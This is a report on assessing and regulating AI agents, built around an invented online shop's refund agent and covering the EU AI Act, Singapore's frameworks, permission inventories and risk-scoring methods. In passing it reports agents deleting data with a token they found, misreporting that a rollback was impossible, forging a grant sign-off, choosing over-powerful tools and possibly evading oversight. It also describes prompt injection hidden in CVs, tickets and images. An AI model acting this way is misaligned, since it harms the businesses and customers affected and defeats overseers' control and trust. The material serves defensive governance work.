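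A system on the Annex III list may still be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for a later assessment. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Under the draft, a component of a larger agentic system isn't exempt either.

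Companies still have only the draft guidelines to work from. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which still describes the text as a draft. Uuk's round-up of 24 November reports no final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

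### The refund agent, and a version that screens applicants

Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of common agents includes one that looks up order histories, answers customers and processes refunds, much like the shop's. The rules they list for it are the duty to disclose that it is AI, EU data-protection law and, if it works on an online platform, the Digital Services Act. It counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The shop's agent doesn't, so it is not high-risk, even though it can close customers' accounts.

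The agent would be high-risk if the shop gave it access to the job-applications mailbox and told it to rank the applicants, invite the best ten to an interview and reject the others by e-mail. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs as an example. Under the draft guidelines, an agent that appreciably influences who gets the job, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, is covered even if it doesn't make the final decision. The exemption wouldn't apply, because the agent would be profiling the applicants.

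Small changes in the task can alter the result, as these invented variants show:

| What the shop uses the agent for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds of up to $20,000 | No | Customer service isn't in Annex III |
| Deciding who may pay by instalments, after judging whether they can repay | Yes | Annex III covers individuals' creditworthiness |
| Converting CVs to one file format | Probably not, if no connected system judges the applicants | A narrow procedural or preparatory task |
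| Ranking applicants for a manager, with no power to contact them | Yes | Annex III covers the evaluation of candidates |
| Answering new employees' questions about company policy | No, unless it also monitors or evaluates them | Recruitment is over |

The agent in the fourth row is high-risk even though it can only produce a list, while the one in the first row can pay out millions and isn't. This makes sense for a law that protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, because an applicant unfairly denied a job may suffer far more than a shop that pays some refunds by mistake. But the shop can learn very little from a finding of "not high-risk" about how much damage an agent's actions could do, and shouldn't treat it as a risk rating.

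If a shop uses one agent to handle both refunds and applicants, the high-risk duties may extend to the whole system. The draft excludes components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose, so it is simpler to use two agents, each with its own permissions.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the shop buys a finished refund agent, the supplier is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop builds the agent on another company's model, the shop is normally both provider and deployer, and the model's developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

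The draft guidelines list three ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose of conventional software usually requires a development project, but an agent may need only one new sentence in its instructions and access to another mailbox. A shop manager who switches a bought-in refund agent to handling job applications could make the shop the provider of a high-risk system.

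According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a 2026 amendment then requires the original supplier to provide technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use. The shop should check for such a clause before signing the contract.

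Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly to this division of labour because a model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises once someone else adds tools and permissions. The deployer often controls both, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that its only duties relevant to performance are to keep logs and monitor the system. This slightly understates the Act's requirements, because deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A provider's instructions could therefore forbid giving the agent access to payments. But none of these duties applies to the ordinary refund agent, whose permissions the shop can set as it likes.

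### When the high-risk duties start

The AI Act's rules for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 in an amending law. The Council gave that law its final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

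One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. The others, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development. A provider preparing now therefore has much the same problem as a user of the NIST framework, with general duties and few official methods for meeting them.

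The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The draft guidelines give that date as 2 August 2026, when the rules were originally due to start, so companies should check it against the amended law. The cut-off date matters more for agents than for most software because suppliers often add tools to agents and replace the underlying model.

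### Articles 9, 14 and 15 applied to an agent

These three articles contain the duties most relevant to an agent's actions. They apply only to high-risk systems, so the test case is the version that screens applicants.

**Article 9** requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life, with regular review. That suits an agent better than a single assessment before launch, because many failures appear only in use. As an example, Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that ended up colluding to raise margins. They say Article 9 partly corrects the weaknesses they find elsewhere in the Act. Their main complaint is that it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They argue that this leaves out harms the provider didn't foresee that emerge from the agent's interaction with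 the world.

This complaint seems too strong, because a provider that can't predict how an agent will go wrong can still limit what the agent can do. If the software lets the screening agent draft rejections but not send them, the agent can't reject anyone, even if it reasons in a way the provider didn't foresee. Limiting permissions is a design measure, so Article 9 can require it.

Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a more serious gap for the shop. It would cover an applicant rejected because of her age but not the shop's own losses from mistaken refunds, even if the same agent caused both.

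**Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Human oversight is straightforward when the agent only ranks applicants, because a manager can read the list and change the order before anyone acts on it. It is harder when the agent sends rejections itself, because the manager can't override a rejection once the agent has sent it, and a stop button prevents only later ones. The article doesn't specify which actions must wait for a person's approval, so the provider has to work that out.

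Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. One could equally conclude that such systems are unsuitable for high-risk uses, because the law requires effective oversight and an agent that rejects 200 people overnight without it would seem to break the law. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, might learn to evade oversight. A stop button would then be of little use, because people might not see the behaviour that would make them press it.

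**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency suit tasks with a known right answer, such as recognising labelled images or predicting who will repay a loan, but that many agent tasks have no such answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They add that "consistency", which the Act doesn't define, usually means how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, so it has the same weakness.

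This criticism applies to some tasks more than others. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days, testers can use the order date to mark many of the agent's refund decisions right or wrong. Choosing among job applicants is much closer to the housing example. The shop also never learns how well rejected applicants would have done, as with the bank's refused borrowers.

But consistency is more useful than the critics acknowledge. A tester can submit a CV twice, changing only the name or the order of the facts, and see whether its rank changes. This works even if people disagree about who the best candidate is.

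Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness fits agents best, because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. They object to the Act's narrow definition of it as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the main remedies. The agent that tried to sign off a research grant in someone else's name was pursuing its goal by forbidden means. It had no technical fault, and a backup copy might well have done the same.

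The Act's cybersecurity duty covers attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves, which should include an applicant hiding the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. Nannini and colleagues say that the duty calls for "privilege minimization outside the generative model", meaning that the surrounding software should enforce the agent's permissions. They based this on the Act itself because the cybersecurity standard was still a confidential working draft when they wrote.

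### Can a provider lawfully sell an agent that changes?

Nannini and colleagues' strongest claim is that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for instance because it stores notes or adapts to feedback.

The Act lets a provider plan for some changes to a system by including them in the assessment it makes before the system goes on sale. But an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance, or alters its purpose, counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. A provider that can't trace changes to its system can't tell which kind has occurred, so it can't show that the system in use is still the one it assessed.

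Suppose the screening agent keeps a page of notes on what the shop's managers like and rewrites it every night. After three months, it ranks graduates of two local universities much higher than it did at launch. If the provider kept every version of the notes, it can find when the preference appeared and undo it. If it overwrote them, nobody can tell whether the agent learned the preference from a manager, a run of good applicants or a hidden instruction in a CV.

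The claim covers only high-risk agents whose changes the provider can't trace, so it doesn't apply to the original refund agent. A provider could avoid the problem by saving each version of the memory or by switching the memory off. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the postponement became law, and the requirements they have in mind now apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the high-risk rules don't stop anyone from selling an agent that drifts, although data-protection and equality law still apply to how it treats applicants.

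Their practical advice is more useful to the shop than the claim about drift. They argue that a provider should first make a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because EU law as a whole depends much more on what an agent does than the AI Act's risk classes do. An agent that writes code for a product may trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, while one that sends personalised marketing may trigger the rules on electronic privacy. Rejecting applicants automatically can trigger the data-protection rule on automated decisions at issue in the SCHUFA case. A company that knows only its agent's purpose would miss some of these laws.

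### The Code of Practice does look at agents

EU law does take some account of what agents do, most clearly in its rules for general-purpose models. The most capable of these count as models with "systemic risk", and the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it puts a model in that group. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how.

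The Code calls for testing models as part of larger systems, with tools and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise much of the Act, describe this part as comparatively comprehensive. On their reading, a developer might have to give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and check whether it starts to take unintended actions as conditions change. The Code also provides for outside evaluators, monitoring after release and a safety margin for uncertainty. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's AI Office explained at a meeting in July 2026 that this monitoring can include a model's behaviour in use.

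Enforcement has also begun to cover agents' actions. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents their models caused, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed.

For the shop, however, the Code has the same limitation as the AI companies' own frameworks. The four risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could fully comply with the Code without testing whether its model pays refunds to the wrong people. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Code's safeguards, which are better suited to single harmful requests, work well against an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies over a long task.

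Following the Code also doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act. The Parliament's research service says that only official standards can create a presumption of conformity, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the Code creates this presumption.

The shop can still benefit indirectly, because developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act doesn't specify how detailed this information must be, so the shop or its supplier should ask for the results of tests in which the model used tools.

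### Laws outside the EU

China has its own rules for agents, and a shop with customers there needs separate legal advice. In the United States, the two best-known state laws target developers of the most powerful models, not businesses that use them. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents.

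SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers some of what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or committing what would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise places its duties on large developers of frontier models. Neither law requires the shop to assess its refund agent, or requires the shop's supplier to do so unless the supplier also develops a frontier model.

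## List what the agent can do and with whose permission

Neither the general frameworks nor the laws give the shop a list of what its agent can do, so the revised assessment begins by making one. This inventory is a table with one row for each kind of action. For each action, the assessor records:

- the tool, and whether it only reads or also writes, meaning that it changes something
- the account the agent uses, and its credentials (the password, key or token that proves it may use the account)
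- the data it can reach
- the people it affects, including those who have never dealt with the agent
- whether anyone can undo it, and how
- whether a person must approve it first, and how long an approval lasts.

Assessors can easily overlook how long an approval lasts. In a case study in IMDA's framework, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval. An approval to edit files lasts for one session, but an approval to run a system command can be permanent for that project or command. An assessor who wrote "needs approval" for both would miss that an approval given in March can still authorise a command in September, unless CodeBuddy flags the later command as suspicious and asks again.

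### What the agent is meant to do and what it may do

The agent's instructions, contract and sales material describe what it is meant to do. To find out what its permissions allow, the assessor has to check the settings of the software that receives its calls, such as the payment service, the customer database and the mail server. Asking the agent can't replace this check, because its answer may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. The logs record what the agent has done so far.

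Accounts and automated workflows often have far more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study that found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specifically about agents, but companies often give agents permissions in the same way.

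Unneeded permissions matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program, which uses a permission only if a programmer has written code for it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds that a wide range of mainstream models choose more powerful tools than their tasks require. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 agents tested did so in over 30 percent of cases. The agents worked in a simulation with a few interchangeable tools, so the shop can't expect the same rates, but it should assume that its agent may use any permission the agent has.

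An agent can need a permission it rarely uses. The shop may have to freeze an account after a fraud only once a year, so a month of logs would probably not show it. The logs can help identify permissions to remove, but someone who knows the work should decide.

### How much to put in one row

An organisation with one agent can list its tools, but one with dozens would struggle to keep such a list current, so GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lists capabilities instead. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* introduces GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which is separate from the TrustX proposal that is also abbreviated ARC. The framework divides an agent system into three elements: its components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how agents are connected, what access each one has, and how people monitor them), and its capabilities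 (what the system can do on its own).

The paper argues that tools are a poor unit because several can do the same job and one can do many. Four different search services all let an agent search the web, for instance, while a single connector to GitHub lets it both submit code and read other people's proposed changes. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date, and people without technical training find capabilities easier to understand. ARC has 13 of them, in three groups:

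| Group | Capabilities | Which ones the refund agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools | Planning and choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversation; handling images, sound and video; official communication; business transactions; internet search; operating a computer through its screen; using other software interfaces | Conversation, official communication, business transactions and software interfaces |
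| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems | Managing files and data |

This choice loses detail that the shop needs. ARC's "file and data management" includes reading, changing and updating records, so looking up an account and closing one count as the same capability. An assessor could truthfully record that capability and still not notice that the agent can close accounts. The capability list also leaves out whose credentials the agent uses and how much it may pay. ARC covers access under design, and its draft list of risks includes overly generous permissions, but this separates access from the action it concerns.

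ARC is more useful to the shop as a list of questions to ask about its agent. The entry on images, for example, is a reminder to ask whether the agent looks at photos of damaged goods that customers attach to tickets. If it does, an attacker could hide instructions in a picture as well as in text.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides permissions more finely than by tool or capability. It applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of each call (such as the recipient or amount), the data that comes back, and the authority an agent passes on to others. An inventory with a row for every possible amount and recipient would be too long to use. A practical rule is to split a row whenever one of its cells needs two different answers. "Manage customer records" has to be split because looking up an account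 only reads data, while closing one changes it. Refunds of $5 and $200 can share a row until the shop requires approval for larger refunds.

### The refund agent's inventory

The shop fills in the table below from its software settings. The agent and the details, including the shop's 50,000 customers, are invented. The table has no approval column because nobody approves any step in the initial setup.

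| Action | Tool and access | Account used | Data reached | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | Meant to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Ticket system, read | The agent's own | All tickets, including text from strangers | Customers who write in | Nothing to undo | Yes |
| Look up an account | Customer database, read | Login shared with the support software | Addresses and orders of all 50,000 customers | Any customer | Nothing to undo, unless the agent passes the data on | Yes, for the customer on the ticket |
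| Issue a refund | Payment service, write; $200 limit not yet tested | The shop's payment key | Order and payment details | The customer and the shop | Only if the customer returns the money | Yes |
| Send an e-mail | Mail server, write; any address | Customer-service mailbox | Anything the agent has read | Any recipient, and anyone the e-mail mentions | No | Yes, to the customer on the ticket |
| Close an account | Customer database, write | Shared login | The account's status | Any customer | Yes, while the data exist | No |
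| Change any customer's details | Customer database, write | Shared login | Every field of all 50,000 records | Any customer | Only if the shop kept the old details | No |

The shop found a sixth action in the database settings. The agent only needs to change an account's status field to close it, but whoever set up the login allowed it to change every field in every customer's record. The agent can therefore replace a customer's e-mail address. If a hidden instruction in a ticket made it enter an attacker's address, the shop's next password-reset message for that customer would go to the attacker. The $200 refund limit wouldn't prevent this, because no refund is involved.

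The agent can change 50,000 accounts but normally needs only one to handle a ticket. Even if each of the 1,000 daily tickets came from a different customer, the agent would have no reason to touch 98 percent of those accounts on a given day.

The shop should remove the sixth permission, since refunds don't require it, and could also limit the agent to one customer's record for each ticket. Companies usually give employees permissions by role because nobody has time to reset them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can set an agent's permissions when it assigns each task, because the task arrives as text the software can read. *Authorization Architectures* warns that the limits of a task can be ambiguous and that someone may manipulate a request to gain too much access. The shop should therefore identify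 the customer from the login used to submit the ticket, not from a name or order number in the text.

### What Singapore's framework adds

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the world's first framework to offer a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. It is guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. In October, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks again, so it is worth checking for a newer version.

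The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The inventory belongs in the first part and mainly records the agent's action space. In the framework's introduction, IMDA distinguishes action space from autonomy, which depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

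IMDA illustrates the difference with two software agents. One can read any file without asking but can't change anything, so it has a small action space and considerable autonomy. The other can change files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a larger action space and less autonomy. The shop can likewise remove the agent's permission to close accounts, or keep it and require someone's approval.

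IMDA also lists factors that affect the impact of a failure, its likelihood, or both. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Factor | Affects | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in this kind of work | Impact | Low, because it handles money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Addresses and order histories |
| Access to external systems | Both | Can e-mail anyone; receives text from strangers |
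| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes as well as reads |
| Reversibility | Impact | Can't recall an e-mail |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses its steps without approval |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | About five steps, with some judgement |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Applies if the shop buys the agent |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, with a single agent |

Version 1.5 added the last two. The factors are a good check on the inventory, but the division between impact and likelihood is too strict, because some factors affect both. Autonomy also affects impact, because nobody is there to stop a wrong payment before it goes out. A wide scope of action can also make failure more likely, if agents tend to choose tools that are more powerful than they need. IMDA says its list isn't exhaustive, and it doesn't weight the factors.

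The entry on external systems may apply even to the ticket system the shop runs itself, because strangers write most of what is in it. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises organisations to trace how untrusted data moves through an agent system, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*. The shop can prepare for this by marking every row in which the agent reads something an outsider wrote.

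IMDA recommends least privilege, enforced in the software and not in the agent's instructions. It also suggests separating agents by function, fixing the procedure they must follow, and having a way to take them offline. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a kit from October that checks, among other things, which tools an agent used and whether it respected its permissions. Testers will therefore need the inventory too, so that they know what those permissions are.

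### Whose permission is it?

IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting on its own or for a particular user, and a central register should track all agents and their permissions. The refund agent has no unique identity in the database because it shares a login with the support software. If a customer's address changes overnight, no one can tell from the logs which of the two changed it.

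Authority should also be limited in scope and time, and agents shouldn't be able to pass it on. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that limits which employees' records the agent may use and how much money it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The shop could likewise give its agent a new payment credential each morning, with a spending limit for that day.

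As a rule of thumb, IMDA says that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For the refund agent, the limit depends on whose authority the shop uses. If the manager who set up the agent can access all 50,000 accounts, the rule would let the agent access them too. But the agent works on requests from customers, each of whom may see and change only one account, so the customer's access is the better limit for looking up and editing records. Customers can't approve their own refunds, so that authority has to come from the shop, and the inventory should name the employee who granted it.

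IMDA acknowledges that the technology for this is still immature. Most systems assume fixed permissions and a single user, so they don't suit agents that need different permissions for each task or that work for several people. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported in November that the Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction. GovTech is building a register of the agents that government agencies use and the officers responsible for them, but a spreadsheet is enough for a business with one agent.

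### Credentials nobody meant to give

An inventory may still be wrong, most dangerously when the agent can find credentials that nobody deliberately gave it. This happened at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted much of the company's data from its hosting provider, Railway. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a token stored on the user's computer.

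PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the company created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab accepts that the set-up process didn't make clear which one to choose.

If PocketOS had listed only the tools it deliberately gave the agent, the list would have left out this token. An assessor therefore needs to search the files and settings the agent can read for passwords, keys and tokens, and check with the issuing service what each one allows. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential the company never issued to it, but this is true only if the agent can't get a copy elsewhere.

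The case also shows why the inventory should record how an action can be undone. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its request to Railway's software interface, which deleted the data immediately. An assessor who had checked only the website would have wrongly recorded the deletion as reversible for 48 hours. At first, Crane's company seemed to have no backup less than three months old. Railway later recovered the data and explained that the deletion had made the other backups look unavailable. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the software interface.

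### Tools added after the review

The inventory can go out of date. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will start a new review, such as a model update, a changed tool, a new business use, odd behaviour or a change in the law. It suggests a lighter review for small changes to the instructions and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. This is sensible, but the length of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since one new sentence could tell the refund agent to start handling job applications.

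What the agent can do may change without anyone at the shop touching it. A supplier might update the mail software so that the same login can forward all incoming messages to another address. The agent would gain a new way to leak data while its instructions and list of tools stayed the same. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing only specific functions of each connected service and by comparing current permissions with the inventory every week.

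### Code and other agents

An assessor can't list every action available to an agent that can run code, because the agent can write a program to do anything that its computer, network connection and credentials allow. The same problem arises with an agent that operates a computer through the screen, because it can click and type wherever a person could. For these agents, the assessor has to list instead the files they can open, the addresses they can contact, the accounts that are logged in, and the credentials stored nearby. IMDA suggests running code in a closed environment with limited access to data and networks, which also shortens this list. The assessor should still check for routes that people don't think of as connections, such as the address look-ups that carried data out of Agentforce.

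None of the refund agent's tools has a name that suggests it runs code. The shop should still check whether any of them, such as one that calculates refunds in a spreadsheet, can run code in the background.

Delegation creates a similar problem, because one agent can use another as a tool. Suppose the shop adds a fraud-checking agent that can see customers' full payment histories and answers the refund agent's questions. The refund agent still has no direct access to those histories, but it can now learn what is in them by asking the fraud-checking agent. If that agent can also block payments, the refund agent may be able to get a payment blocked.

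*Authorization Architectures* recommends giving a sub-agent no more authority than its part of the task requires. That wouldn't solve this problem, because the fraud-checking agent needs its access for its own work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) instead checks at the design stage how agents' permissions combine across a company, to find combinations that need approval or a redesign. The shop can do this on a small scale by copying the second agent's rows into the refund agent's inventory and noting which requests the second agent would accept. If another company runs that agent and won't disclose its permissions, the shop should enter "unknown" rather than assume the agent can only read.

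## Score each action by likelihood, severity and reversibility

The inventory lists what the shop's agent can do, but not which actions to worry about first. To rank them, the assessor scores each action on how likely it is to go wrong, how much harm would follow and whether anyone could undo it. Published methods combine these scores in different ways, and a poorly chosen method can put the worst action at the bottom of the list.

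### GovTech's two scores and two thresholds

The scoring method in GovTech's ARC framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, is the easiest to copy. The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, called the relevance threshold, and any risk that reaches both minimums needs controls. Impact depends on the field of work, the use, the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. Likelihood depends on how the system could fail and, for attacks, on how easily someone could repeat them and how much access they would need.

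GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* describes each score, in somewhat more detail than this:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; seen in comparable systems |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm to people | Possible under certain circumstances |
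| 2 | Under $10,000, and no harm to people | Unlikely but possible |
| 1 | Minimal or no consequences | Rare |

The same guide offers sample thresholds for three kinds of organisation. Hospitals, banks, law firms and government bodies should deal with any risk that scores at least 3 for both likelihood and impact, and any with an impact of 4 or more, however unlikely. Early-stage start-ups and teams building internal tools can limit themselves to risks with an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 3, plus any with an impact of 5. For e-commerce and similar businesses, the threshold is 3 on both scales, with no exception for severe risks. An online shop that copied this sample could ignore an unlikely but catastrophic risk that a start-up would have to address. This looks like an oversight, and the shop should add an exception for such risks.

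ARC then lists controls for each risk. For accidental deletion, these controls include withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it, requiring a person's approval for destructive changes, and keeping old versions of files. Finally, the assessor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### ARC's two invented agents

The ARC paper tries the method on two hypothetical systems: a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports, and a coding agent that builds simple web apps and deploys them to a test environment.

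| | Research assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Controls required | 17 | Not stated |

The paper attributes the coding agent's longer list partly to its having more risks and partly to its lower threshold. But the ten extra risks would have added only about three of the fifteen extra entries if the same share of risks had been relevant for both agents. The other twelve or so must come from higher scores, the lower threshold or both.

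The published scores let readers test the effect of the different thresholds on only one of the two agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* includes a table of scores for the research assistant, in which nine risks are relevant. Lowering the minimum likelihood from 4 to 3 adds none, because no risk in the table combines a likelihood of 3 with an impact of 3 or more. At the coding agent's threshold, the research assistant would therefore still have nine or ten relevant risks against the coding agent's 25, and the whole gap would come from the agents and how the assessors scored them. Nobody outside GovTech can apply the research assistant's stricter threshold to the coding agent, because the paper gives only one of the coding agent's scores. That risk, accidental deletion of data, has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, so it passes both thresholds. Some of the other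 24 may have a likelihood of exactly 3 and would drop out.

These counts are only illustrative. The table has 28 entries, not 38, and only three of its nine relevant risks are among the ten named in the text. The published register contains 46 risks, so a system could not have 48, and the totals probably come from an earlier version. One risk, difficulty in auditing failures, appears twice in the table, once with an impact of 1 and once with an impact of 2. The difference doesn't matter here, but a single point can decide whether a risk near the threshold gets any controls.

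The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model proposes the scores and the user corrects them. In a small internal pilot, users rated its accuracy 4.4 out of 5, and all said it at least halved the time an assessment took. This shows that GovTech's staff found the scores plausible, but not that risks scored 4 for likelihood happen more often than risks scored 2.

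### Reversibility as a separate factor

ARC has no separate score for reversibility. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats it as a separate factor in deciding how closely software should monitor an agent while it works. The other factors are the stakes of an action and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.

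The approach uses no numbers, so it can't distinguish a $5 payment from a $5 million one. Its categories also overlap. The refund agent pays customers through another company's software, and actions taken that way count as conditionally reversible. The assessor has to check what reversals that service allows.

Irreversible actions are rare among agents in general but common for the refund agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If the refund agent sends one e-mail per ticket, its 1,000 e-mails and 300 refunds make up 26 percent of its 5,000 daily calls. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, so the shop shouldn't rely on the overall figure.

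### AURA's weighted average

*AURA* scores a single action in its context, so the same refund can get a low score for a verified customer and a high one for a stranger. The assessor, or a language model, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context that applies. The raw score, called gamma, is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d)]

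Here s(c,d) is the rating for dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u(d) is the weight of the dimension. The outer sum covers all dimensions, and the inner sum covers the contexts within each one. Dividing by the total weight puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised γ = 100 × γ / Σ u(d)

Under the sample thresholds, an agent may automatically carry out an action that scores below 30. Actions that score from 30 to 60 need some safeguard, and those above 60 go to a person.

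In a weighted average, several good ratings can offset one very bad one. Suppose a customer seems to have asked the refund agent to close an account. The assessor rates the closure 1.0 on reversibility, the worst possible rating, and 0.1 on four other dimensions, with all five weighted equally. The average is 0.28, so the normalised score is 28 and the agent may go ahead. One of AURA's suggested weightings makes this worse. It gives risks specific to the action only 10 percent of the total weight, so even the worst rating on all of them adds 10 points to the score.

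AURA includes a warning sign for such cases. It multiplies the standard deviation of the ratings by 200 to get a concentration score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the ratings are more spread out. The account closure scores 72. When the average is low but the spread is wide, AURA recommends reviewing the outliers. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so the shop would have to add its own rule to stop the closure.

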